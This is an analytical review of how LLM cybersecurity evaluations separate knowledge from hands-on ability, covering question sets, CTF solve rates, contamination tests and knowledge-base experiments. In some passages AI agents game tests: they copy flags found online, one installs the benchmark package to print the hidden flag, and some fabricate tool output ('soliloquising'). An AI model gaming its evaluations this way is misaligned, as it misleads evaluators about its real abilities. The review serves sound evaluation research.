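GPT-4-Turbo scored 15 points higher than Llama on the same questions, but it also marked the answers and may have been biased towards its own style. To check this, the researchers had Qwen, a model from another developer, re-mark GPT-4-Turbo's answers. Qwen gave them 55.26%, more than GPT-4-Turbo had. This is some evidence against bias, but Qwen may give high marks in general, and the researchers do not report its marks for Llama. If the gap is real, Llama recognised about as many methods as GPT-4-Turbo but could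 produce far fewer.

### From single facts to whole challenges

Solve rates on actual challenges were lower still. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models solved at most 30% of even the simpler CTF challenges. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares GPT-4o's score of 87.83% on the multiple-choice questions with its 19.5% solve rate on CTF tasks without retrieved documents. It concludes that the main bottleneck is applying knowledge rather than storing it.

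Because a challenge usually requires several facts, such a gap would appear even if the model applied its knowledge perfectly. If GPT-4o had a 0.878 probability of knowing each fact, independently of the others, it would know all the facts for 52% of challenges that need five and 27% of those that need ten. The open-ended score is arguably a better estimate of that probability, because challenges don't offer answer options either. Using that score, 0.507, the model would know all the facts for 26% of challenges that need two and 13% of those that need three. The observed 19.5% lies between these last two figures.

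The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a model that knows one fact about a cipher probably knows related facts too. Tool failures also lower solve rates. But the calculation shows that a solve rate far below a question score is not by itself evidence of poor reasoning.

The size of the gap also depends on which challenges the evaluators choose. Ji and colleagues report a baseline of 39 out of 100 on Intercode-CTF, an easier collection, before adding their own system, CTFAgent. Neither figure comes from the challenges behind the CTFKnow questions. A better test would give a model those challenges and count how often it failed one after correctly answering the questions about it.

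### Knowing which step is right

Questions about procedures should come closest to hands-on work. CSEBenchmark, which Wang and colleagues built for *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, allows a comparison between these and other types of question. Two security practitioners sorted its 345 knowledge points into 121 factual, 136 conceptual and 88 procedural, and a third expert settled disagreements.

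Wang and colleagues took more care than most to exclude lucky guesses. They put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and asked every question several times. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly every time.

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models, with 85.42% overall. It scored 94.85% on factual questions, 94.84% on conceptual ones and 81.83% on procedural ones. The median model scored about 92% on both factual and conceptual questions and 71.86% on procedural ones. Procedural questions make up 72% of the set, so the overall score mostly reflects them.

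The models did well on common commands and badly on specialised tools, such as software for forensics or network analysis. The researchers attribute this to how rarely such tools appear in training data. No model reached 80% on one conceptual point, the difference between brute-force password guessing and password spraying. A model that gets this wrong could still detect such an attack by inferring it from the failed logins, as in the example of the accountant.

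Even a procedural question only requires a model to choose the right step, which is easier than carrying it out. *KaliBench* goes a little further by testing whether a model can turn a plain-language request into a correct command for a real security tool, and it scores each part of the command separately.

On CSEBenchmark, DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length, scored 80.62%, while V3 scored 84.92%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may not make up for poor recall and may even distort it. However, they tried three kinds of prompt on V3 and kept the best result for each question, but used only one kind on R1, so some of the four-point difference may come from V3's extra tries.

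The researchers then gave four models three more tests to see whether the gaps they had found affect other work. In two of the tests, models look for vulnerabilities in code. In the third, CTI-RCM, they match descriptions of vulnerabilities to types of weakness. The researchers reran the items each model got wrong, adding to the prompt up to five questions and answers from CSEBenchmark on topics where that model had scored below 90%.

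The models corrected between 8% and 84% of their errors. Llama-3.1-8B corrected the largest share, going from 373 errors to 59 on VulDetectBench, one of the code tests. GPT-4o corrected 15% of its errors on that test, 25% on the other code test and 9% on CTI-RCM.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers repeated only the items a model had got wrong, so any change could only improve the score, and right answers that turned wrong with the new prompt would not be counted. A second try might also have corrected some errors without any added material. Finally, five entries about unsafe pointers might make a model more likely to call any code vulnerable, which would correct its missed vulnerabilities but create false alarms among the items the researchers did not repeat.

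The researchers also don't describe any comparison with entries on topics the model already knew. They mention that an entry about the programming language Go helped a model find a flaw in C++ code, so some of the benefit may have come from a general hint about what to look for.

### High scores that no longer separate models

By early 2025, some models were already close to the maximum score on specialised question sets. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) present a set of MITRE tests for offensive cyber operations. One of these, TACTL, is a multiple-choice test of what a competent attacker should know, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first model they found to answer over 90% of it correctly. R1's scores on TACTL and CSEBenchmark are about ten points apart. "Security knowledge" has no fixed scale, because the tests use different questions and may mark answers differently.

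OCCULT also tests models as agents in a simulated network called CyberLayer. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the Llama and Mixtral families did markedly better there than earlier models. Those results don't include R1, so they can't show whether its knowledge of attacks would have made it a better attacker.

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all from 2025. The leading models approached or reached perfect scores on two general question sets, the security part of MMLU and an 80-question version of CyberMetric. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can still identify a weak model, but it can't rank the strong ones, even if they differ widely at hands-on work.

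The researchers also collected questions from websites where people share material from professional certification exams. On Cisco's networking exams, the top models consistently reached 80%, which the researchers used as a typical passing mark. Scores were much lower on exams for Fortinet's security products, where the best was 62.4%. Many of those questions concern how to configure and manage one company's equipment. This result resembles CSEBenchmark's finding about specialised tools, which came from tests of older models.

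Keppler and colleagues report that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the questions on ISA/IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. It scored 81%, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse. But there were only 53 questions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 43 right and would have failed with 42. I wouldn't read much into one model passing and the others failing.

The exam questions were public, so models may have seen some of them in training. The questions also exclude diagrams and have no hands-on component, and Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that practical configuration is underrepresented. A model that fails the Fortinet questions probably lacks facts that an administrator of that equipment needs. It might still be able to do the job if given the manual, but the test doesn't measure that.

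### More knowledge but no more solved challenges

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's safety evaluation of Nova Premier before its public release. The researchers compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on several public sets of security questions and forty public CTF challenges. Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions, but its solve rate on the challenges did not consistently improve. The researchers take this to mean that more factual knowledge did not make the model better at carrying out attacks.

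Their own descriptions of six attempts suggest another explanation. Nova Premier solved one simple challenge by recognising that a program was compressed, decompressing it and running it. In another, it planned an attack on the way a Python program loaded saved data, but a content filter stopped it before it produced the final input. In the other four, on cryptography and memory errors, it described a suitable approach but stopped before completing the detailed work.

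Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this stopping to safety training, not to a lack of technical knowledge. If they are right, Nova Premier's ability could have risen with its knowledge without affecting the solve rate. But the six descriptions are also compatible with the model having been unable to do the detailed work, which would support Krishna and colleagues' conclusion about ability.

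Safeguards also affect the two tests unequally, because a question about how a type of flaw works is less likely to trigger a filter than an attempt to exploit such a flaw. A company that strengthens its filters could therefore lower a model's solve rate more than its question score without changing what the model knows or how well it reasons.

Testing with the safeguards switched off, as AISI did for Zero Energy, would have helped. METR, a research organisation, reviewed a different part of Amazon's evaluation, on automated AI research, and recommended repeating some of those tests with the safeguards off.

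The scoring is another problem. Amazon counted the items that each model solved "in a single response". The descriptions show Nova Premier running several commands in a row, so this probably means one attempt at each challenge rather than one message. With one attempt at each of forty challenges, chance matters a lot. If a new model's true solve rate were 30%, its predecessor's were 20%, and every result were independent, the new model would still solve no more challenges than its predecessor nearly one time in five.

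The evaluation supports the narrow claim that Nova Premier, with its safeguards on, improved on security questions but gained little at CTF challenges. That result is relevant to the risk from the released product, but it can't establish that knowledge fails to turn into ability.

### Comparisons from 2026

Few reports from 2026 give scores on both security questions and security tasks for the same models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does so for four openly available models from 2025, including Meta's own Code World Model (CWM). The questions came from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

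Meta also used three hands-on tests: Cybench, a public collection of 40 professional-level CTF challenges; ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box; and a private set of 12 challenges that require a complete attack on a program. The models had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

| | WMDP-cyber questions | Cybench, solved of 40 | Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | Private set, solved of 12 |
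|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

The model with the highest question score solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the model with the lowest question score solved the most. But they differed by only four challenges out of forty, and if results were independent, two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The nine-point difference on the questions is much less likely to be due to chance. If the reversed ranking is real, it may reflect a difference between knowledge and reasoning, since Llama 4 Maverick does not reason at length before answering, while Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting.

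Meta also noticed what it calls "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b, in which the model gave general advice on a challenge without attempting it. Its true ability may therefore be higher than 11 out of 40, which would strengthen the contrast with its question score.

Question scores fit the results better on Hack The Box than on Cybench. No model took over any of the ten machines, but the two with the higher question scores completed about 54% of the intermediate steps, and the other two about 41%. The procedure may explain the difference. Meta told the models which types of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete, and when a model failed a step, it received the correct result and moved on to the next. Knowledge of each step may have mattered more because the models had less to plan and a failed step didn't stop them from attempting later ones. This explanation is a guess based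 on four models and ten machines. If it is right, question scores should track results on guided tasks better than on unguided ones, which would be worth testing on a larger scale.

The gap between question scores and solve rates persisted in these 2025 models, which answered 61% to 71% of the questions correctly but solved 18% to 28% of the Cybench challenges. The newest models may not have a gap of the same size, given how many of Irregular's single-task challenges GPT-6 Astra solved.

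Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, people attempting offensive cyber tasks got no statistically significant benefit from AI and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. The new study finds that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

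It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better knowledge, because scores on the general question sets were already close to their ceiling in 2025. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* shows GPT-4o's results beside the 76% that a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored on a different set of CTF challenges, but warns that the figures are not comparable. Some developers have moved away from security questions. The cyber chapter of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists two tests, CyberGym and HackerBench, while the multiple-choice WMDP test appears in the chapter on biology and chemistry.

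## How much of a solved challenge is remembered?

An evaluator learns more about an agent's ability from a hands-on challenge than from a question set, but the agent can still solve the challenge from memory if the model's training data included a write-up. Outside evaluators can't search the training data of commercial models, so they estimate the effect of memory by comparing results on old and new challenges, on public and private programs, or on the same challenges under different instructions.

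### How solutions get into training data

Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) built *NYU CTF Bench* from 200 challenges used in New York University's yearly competition from 2017 to 2023. More than 3,000 people enter the preliminary round, and players have published write-ups and code for many of the challenges. The researchers then put the whole collection online. Each challenge comes with a file containing both the description a model sees during a test and the correct flag, which the testing software hides from the model. A developer gathering public code for training could easily collect this file too.

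In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) report the knowledge cutoffs of three models they tested on this collection: April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are later than the last of the challenges, so the models could have seen the solutions, though the dates don't prove that they did.

Public records of real vulnerabilities usually reveal less than a write-up does. A CVE entry often describes the flaw in a few sentences and links to bug reports for the details. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds tests from such records. Some of the bug reports included the developers' own fix, which was removed so that agents couldn't copy it. Working attacks are scarcer, and the paper cites a study in which only 4.2% of 75,807 CVEs had public attack code within a year. A model may therefore remember what was wrong with a program,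 and perhaps how its developers fixed it, without having seen a working attack.

### Remembering a solution or knowing the technique

Only some of the help a model gets from training data is contamination. Suppose a challenge uses a fictional web shop that accepts the price of each item from the customer's browser. A model that remembers the flag can submit it without opening the shop. A model that remembers the write-up knows that the price is the weak point, but still has to change it and find the flag. Another model may never have seen this challenge but know that some shops accept prices from the browser without checking them, which would help it with other shops too. A model without even that knowledge could notice the price in its own request and try a lower one.

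Only the first two models would do worse on a different shop with the same kind of flaw. The third also relies on stored knowledge, but a human expert would use the same knowledge, and a cyber evaluation should measure that too. A write-up in the training data therefore contaminates a test of the challenge it describes, but it is ordinary study material for other challenges.

Occasionally a transcript shows recall directly. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a behaviour that the developers of the EnIGMA agent called soliloquising. The model writes both sides of an exchange with the computer without running anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in 38.4% of its attempts on InterCode-CTF, an older public collection, and the survey gives a rate of 14.1% for leaked solutions. When a flag produced this way is correct,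 memory is the only plausible source. Soliloquising is an unreliable way to solve challenges, and Peng and colleagues suspect it mostly happens when the model is struggling.

A model may also remember a vulnerability without remembering how to exploit it. Peng and colleagues gave agents a challenge with a publicly known flaw, and in about 57% of the runs they examined, the agent correctly named the CVE but couldn't build a working attack. A transcript that mentions the right CVE therefore doesn't show that the model remembered a solution.

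### New challenges from live competitions

Most solves leave no such trace, so evaluators compare scores instead. Let $P$ be a model's score on public challenges and $F$ its score on new challenges that are equally hard. Let $r$ be the share of the public challenges for which the model remembers a solution. If it always succeeds on those and solves the rest at its normal rate, then

$$P = r + (1-r)F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{P-F}{1-F}.$$

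Without memory, the model would have scored $F$ on the public challenges too, so memory accounts for a fraction $(P-F)/P$ of its public solves.

Lee and colleagues took their new challenges from live competitions, before anyone had published write-ups. Entering every agent as a separate team would distort the scoreboard, but agents sharing one account could see which challenges the others had solved. The researchers therefore placed their CTFusion software between the agents and the competition's server. It keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge.

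GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed in five live competitions in July and August 2025, each in two agent frameworks, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Every agent had three attempts at a challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. The six combinations of model and framework solved an average of 14.4% of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench but 6.3% of the live ones. All six did worse in the live competitions, and each model's rate fell by more than half.

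If the two sets were equally hard, the formula gives $r \approx 8.6\%$, and about 56% of the models' public solves came from memory. But if the models would have scored 10% on new challenges as hard as the public ones, that share falls to 31%. The estimate depends heavily on the sets' relative difficulty, which the researchers could measure only roughly.

They used the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, assigns to each event based on participation, results and votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6 and the NYU events 31.6, so the live challenges were probably somewhat harder. Two live events, with weights of 69 and 55, account for this difference. The other three have weights of about 25, below the NYU average. Comparing only those three with the NYU challenges would remove some of the uncertainty, although a weight applies to a whole event and is weak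 evidence of how hard any one challenge is.

The budget may have widened the gap. On the NYU challenges, 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent had spent its $3. If the live challenges took longer to solve, more attempts would have run out of money, even when the agent's approach was right.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination, and call their results indicative. They also note that the three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so public challenges may still be useful for comparing models. This is weak evidence, since three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

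*SWE-rebench* (2025) makes a similar comparison for ordinary programming. It uses a continuous supply of new tasks from software projects, and suggests that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older public benchmark.

Players publish write-ups after a competition ends, so the same challenges can't fairly compare next year's models with this year's. The three models that Lee and colleagues tested are also old, and the best combination solved less than 10% of the live challenges. Memory might account for a smaller share of stronger models' solves, because they can solve more without it. But stronger models might also remember more, since more write-ups have appeared since then.

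### Telling a model not to remember

Reusing the same challenges keeps difficulty constant. Lee and colleagues ran the D-CIPHER agent on the 180 public challenges again, with an added instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment, and to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 solved 17 challenges, down from 26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 18, down from 23. The two models' combined solves fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers infer that a significant part of the agent's original success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

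The drop from 13.6% to 9.7% in the solve rate could still be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of 2.4 points, and $z$ is about 1.6. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

That calculation is the wrong one for this experiment, because both sets of runs used the same challenges. A paired test considers only the cases in which the result changed. If $b$ is the number of solves lost under the instruction and $c$ the number gained, then

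$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The totals give $b-c = 14$ but not $b$ and $c$ separately. If the models lost 14 solves and gained none, $z$ would be 3.7 and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If they lost 34 and gained 20, $z$ would be 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A list of which challenges each run solved would give $b$ and $c$, and therefore $z$.

If a model's score drops clearly when a prompt tells it to ignore the write-ups it remembers, the drop would still be hard to interpret. The prompt can't remove a write-up from the model's weights, and an evaluator can't check whether the model has ignored it. The model might not mention a familiar solution but still try the right approach first, in which case the drop would understate the role of memory.

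The instruction may also have suppressed more than the researchers intended. They wanted the agent to keep using general security knowledge, but a model could easily think a ban on pre-trained knowledge covered that too. It might then avoid a standard technique it would otherwise have tried, and the drop would overstate the role of memory.

Giving the same instruction in live competitions would help distinguish these explanations. Those challenges have no published solutions to remember, so any drop would have another cause. Measuring a drop would take many challenges, however, because D-CIPHER solved only about 5% of the live ones to begin with.

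### Answers found online during a test

An agent with internet access can look up a write-up instead of remembering it. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding web search to D-CIPHER and telling it to begin every challenge with a search. Its solve rate on the public challenges, averaged across the three models, rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

In the logs, the researchers counted 71 attempts to use published solutions. The agent copied a flag in 63 of these and followed a write-up in the other 8. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains the flags, and printed the flag it needed.

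An agent that copies a flag from a website is using supplied knowledge, not recall or reasoning, and the answer would have been available to a model that knew nothing about security. Searching can also be legitimate. Human players look up tools and techniques during a competition, and in one logged run the agent found a general guide to a type of flaw and then analysed the program itself. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from such searches, because the 71 cases are attempts, and an agent could make several at one challenge.

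Copying a solution from the internet is easier to detect than recalling one from training, because the log records which pages the agent opened. An evaluator can discard runs in which the agent copied a solution, or switch off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but neither step prevents the model from recalling solutions it learned in training.

### Vulnerabilities from before and after the cutoff

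An evaluator can compare real vulnerabilities that became public before a model's knowledge cutoff with those that became public later. SEC-bench makes this comparison with 15 randomly chosen vulnerabilities from each period, using GPT-4o (cutoff September 2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (cutoff August 2023). Each model had two separate tasks, producing an input that triggers the flaw and writing a patch that fixes it.

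| | Solved before the cutoff, of 15 | Solved after the cutoff, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, triggering the flaw | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, triggering the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, patching | 5 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, patching | 3 | 2 |

No row differs by more than one task. Lee, Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference between the two periods (p = 0.27).

With only 15 older and 15 newer vulnerabilities, however, an effect would have had to be very large to be statistically significant. GPT-4o patched five of the older vulnerabilities, and it would have had to patch none of the newer ones for the drop to be significant at the usual 5% level. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in its patching rate runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 41. If memory doubled a model's success rate from 20% to 40%, an evaluator would need about 80 vulnerabilities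 from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The test behind the p-value is also hard to interpret, because it compares pairs and the two periods contain different vulnerabilities with no natural pairing. If the pairs are the four rows of the table, the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.125. The scores for triggering flaws add almost no evidence, because models that solve one task in thirty can hardly do worse.

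The dates are also imprecise, because the researchers used the date the CVE identifier was reserved, and people may have discussed the bug in public before then. A new flaw in an old program isn't entirely new to a model either, since the program's source code may have been in its training data for years. The tasks also supplied a description of the flaw and a crash report, so the models had less need to remember them.

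Date splits become harder to use as newer models replace older ones, because there are few vulnerabilities to test on after a recent cutoff. The researchers chose two models with early cutoffs for this reason. Peng and colleagues list other tests that rely on dates, including Cybench, which draws on competitions from 2022 to 2024. Those competitions were recent when Cybench's developers chose them, but they all took place before Gemini 2.5 Flash's cutoff. Peng and colleagues write that limiting a test to a time window can delay contamination but not prevent it.

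### Programs that nobody has published

Evaluators can avoid this by writing their own tasks and keeping them private, or by testing models on real systems with no known flaw, where there is no published solution to recall. The security firm XBOW commissioned 104 original challenges and kept them confidential before releasing them. According to Peng and colleagues, it also put canary strings in them, unique pieces of text that help reveal whether a later model has trained on the material. But after the release, it was up to developers to keep the challenges out of training data.

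*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) went further with SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, or binary, without the source code. Analysts need this skill for malware and for commercial software whose makers don't release the code.

Even a vague memory of a program can distort a reverse-engineering test, because recognising the program reveals its purpose and general structure, which is much of what the agent is supposed to discover. *SRE-Bench*, a project page from DAPLab at Columbia University, also argues that an agent that recognises a program doesn't have to analyse it, so its score measures memory. For many other cyber tasks, contamination matters mainly if the model has seen the particular flaw or solution.

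Specialists therefore spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines of code each. The programs include games, file compressors, network software, firmware and harmless imitations of malware. The team compiled them in different ways and protected many of the results against analysis, which produced 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks that can be graded automatically, 1,572 in total.

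The researchers also looked for shortcuts by letting agents attack unfinished versions of the test. In one early version, the name of a hidden feature was readable in the binary. An agent found the feature by searching for text, a shortcut that keeping the task private would not have prevented.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 61.4% of the six tasks per binary and fully solved 31.5% of the binaries. GPT-6 Astra completed 92.4% and fully solved 82.3%. These figures exclude runs that produced no gradable result. Astra had 81 of those, largely because it refused. If these runs count as failures, Astra fully solved 57% of the 262 binaries and Sol 31%. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) counts them as failures in its published results for the same test. With safeguards off and no spending limit, Astra fully solved a binary in 88.0% of its attempts.

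Recall of published solutions can't explain Astra's results, because nobody had published any. But as with Zero Energy, the agents need a lot of stored knowledge, in this case of programming languages, file formats, processor instructions and analysis tools.

Keeping the tasks secret has drawbacks. Other researchers can't inspect them for mistakes, although Spence and colleagues offer to run models for them. Testing a commercial model also means sending it the binaries, so the evaluators have to trust its developer not to train on them. Adding a program to the test takes more than 260 hours of expert work. The 262 binaries come from far fewer programs, most of which appear in 16 versions, so a model that is good at one of the games will probably do well on many of its versions.

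### A familiar program with 200 changed lines

A low score on private tasks doesn't by itself show that a model's scores on public ones came from memory, because the private tasks may be harder. Spence and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on the effect of public code. They gave two models the same compression task with three different programs, each compiled in the same eight ways, without protection. The agent had to work out how the program compresses files, then restore the original contents exactly.

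The first program was a new compressor of about 1,100 lines. The second was a public variant of gzip in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines. The third was RevCompress, one of the full-size private programs from SRE-Bench.

| Program | Model | Fully solved, of 8 | Average score, of 6 | Cost | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and new | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 6.00 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
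| Small and new | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 6.00 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Public, with changes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 6.00 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Public, with changes | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 6.00 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| Large and new | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 5.62 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
| Large and new | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 3.75 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

The small program shows that a private task isn't necessarily difficult. Spence and colleagues argue that comparing the other two shows the effect of familiarity, because models may recognise the public program and skip much of the analysis.

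The difference is large for GPT-5.5, which solved eight builds in one case and three in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight and seven, so familiarity made little difference to its solve counts. But RevCompress cost it 14 times as much as the modified gzip and took nearly ten times as long. With enough time, a strong model may be able to solve a challenge without relying on memory. In that case, contamination will affect the cost before it affects the score, and evaluators who report only solve rates would miss it.

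The experiment doesn't prove that familiarity caused the difference. It used one program of each kind, and RevCompress may have a more complicated design than gzip. A fairer comparison would match several public and private programs for size and complexity. The eight builds of each program also shouldn't count as eight independent tests.

The models also could not have succeeded just by repeating what they knew. A decoder for ordinary gzip would presumably fail on the modified version, where the decoded files had to be exactly right, so the models probably recalled the general design and worked out the changes. Their solutions would then combine knowledge and reasoning.

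Researchers can also do the opposite and change a challenge's appearance while keeping its solution. Peng and colleagues report that the developers of CHECKMATE, an automated attack system, removed identifying names from 120 public test systems. A model that depends on recognising a name should do worse on the altered versions. Peng and colleagues object that removing names doesn't erase a model's memory of how such attacks work. That is a problem only if the evaluator wants to exclude general knowledge, since someone who has learned a technique should be able to use it on an unfamiliar system.

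A more serious difficulty is that function names help models even when there is nothing to remember. Compiled programs often contain the names programmers gave their functions, and developers can strip these out without changing what the program does. On SRE-Bench, stripping the names reduced the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of three stronger models by 10% to 15%, while GPT-6 Astra's score did not fall. The programs are private, so none of the models could have remembered them. The names most likely helped by indicating what each function was for.

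If a model does worse after an evaluator renames everything in a public challenge, it may have lost a useful clue rather than a remembered solution. Making the same change to private challenges would show how much losing the clue lowers the score. If a model's score fell by 20 points on the public challenges and by 15 on comparable private ones, only the 5-point difference would be evidence of contamination.

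## What changes when the missing facts are supplied?

Besides comparing old challenges with new ones to remove the effect of what a model remembers, an evaluator can supply the information the model lacks. The evaluator runs an agent on a set of tasks, runs it again with the relevant information in its input, and treats the rise in score as the amount by which the missing information had lowered it. Using the same tasks in both runs keeps their difficulty constant.

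In the earlier formula, the rise is $(1-k)(a-b)$, the share of missing facts times how much a fact helps. A small rise may therefore mean that the model already knew nearly everything or that it could not use the facts it received. If the evaluator added only facts, a large rise shows that the model lacked some of them, but researchers have often added other help too, and then a large rise does not show this.

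### Separate scores for finding and exploiting a flaw

Most tests of hacking agents give one score for a whole attack. An agent that overlooks the flaw never gets to try exploiting it, and receives the same failing score as an agent that finds the flaw but can't exploit it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the two stages separately on 70 deliberately vulnerable web systems.

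In the first stage, the agent examined a system with scanning tools and had to give the CVE identifier of the system's flaw. In the second, it tried to exploit the flaw, and succeeded if the attack had the expected effect, such as giving it a command line on the server. If an agent failed the first stage, the testing software paused the run and put the correct identifier into the agent's prompt, so every agent attempted every exploit.

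The researchers ran all of this on two agent frameworks, each with two models, both with and without a knowledge base of proof-of-concept templates. A proof of concept is an input or short program that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, and a template is a standard version that the agent adapts to its target.

| Framework and model | Found, no knowledge base | Found, with it | Exploited, no knowledge base | Exploited, with it |
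|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 87.1% | 61.4% | 81.4% |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 47.1% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 84.3% | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 45.7% | 87.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

For Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro, finding rose by 33 points and exploitation by 20. In the other three configurations, finding rose by 23 to 41 points and exploitation by 20 to 23.

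Yu and colleagues also ran five agent frameworks, all with Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 of the systems. Without the knowledge base, the agents named the right flaw in 134 of 250 runs and exploited it in 142. The researchers counted 51 cases, apparently from these runs, in which an agent failed to find the flaw but exploited it once given its identifier. An ordinary test, which doesn't supply the identifier, would have counted those 51 as failures and recorded only 91 successes.

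In the same counts, agents exploited 68% of the flaws they had found themselves (91 of 134) and 44% of those they had to be told about by CVE number (51 of 116). A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't explain it, so in those 51 cases the agents probably already knew something about the flaw and hadn't connected it with the system they were attacking. The lower rate isn't surprising, since agents are more likely to overlook the flaws they know least about.

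With the knowledge base, all five frameworks found between 84% and 90% of the flaws, but they exploited between 62% and 90%. They all used the same model and knowledge base, so this spread comes mostly from the software around the model. Hexstrike-AI went from 33 exploits to 45. NeuroSploit went from 27 to 31, a gain that could easily be due to chance, and Yu and colleagues think its strict rules for checking commands kept it from varying its inputs. An evaluator who had tested only NeuroSploit might have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was missing very few facts.

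### Templates contain finished reasoning

The agents had the correct identifier in both conditions, so the rise of about 20 points in exploitation must come from the other material in the knowledge base. Yu and colleagues attribute it to knowledge the models had lacked. But the person who wrote a template had already analysed the flaw, worked out what input would trigger it and tested the result, so an agent that receives the template can skip most of those steps.

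The researchers' account of the failures supports the same conclusion. Without the knowledge base, agents often completed an injected input incorrectly or miscalculated a memory offset, the distance from one place in a program's memory to another. A model normally has to work out the offset for each program, so a template with the number filled in would replace that calculation rather than supply a missing fact.

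The effect on the estimate can be large. As in the earlier example, $k$ is at most $S/a$, which for Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro is 61.4/81.4, or 75%. The model would then lack the key fact on at least 25% of the systems. If bare facts, without templates, would have raised exploitation only to 70%, the limit on $k$ would rise to 88% and the minimum share of systems where the model lacks the key fact would fall to 12%.

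Yu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, writing that the gains on known vulnerabilities also show how much the models depend on earlier exploit templates. They suggest that future tests give an agent only the vulnerable web address, the parameter and the general category of weakness, so that it has to build the attack itself.

### Reading a scan or knowing what to look for

The knowledge base prevented most of the agents' misses, even though it did not shorten the scan output that the researchers blame for them. They think the agents lose focus in this long, unstructured output and fail to pick out the important details. Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro missed 32 flaws without the knowledge base and 9 with it. In the other configurations, misses fell by between 59% and 76%.

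Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to agents being able to match a system's version number and other identifying details against the knowledge base. This suggests that the agents had been missing facts. An agent may read a version number correctly but not know that this version has a flaw, or it may recognise the flaw but be unable to produce the CVE number that the test requires. The score for finding therefore partly measures memory for catalogue numbers, like the CTIBench question about "System Information Discovery".

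However, a list of things to look for also makes a long text easier to read. If the knowledge base covered little beyond the flaws in the test, finding the right one would have been something like answering a multiple-choice question. A third condition could separate the explanations by giving the agent a short, clean summary of each scan and no knowledge base. If the rate of finding flaws rises to nearly 87%, the agent had trouble reading the scans, and if it stays near 54%, the agent lacked the facts.

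The paper's headline contrast between exploiting up to 90% of the flaws and finding about 50% mixes two conditions, because the 90% comes from runs with the knowledge base and the 50% from runs without it. With the knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI found 45 of the 50 flaws and exploited 45. Without it, the framework found 27 and exploited 33.

### Hints together with better tools

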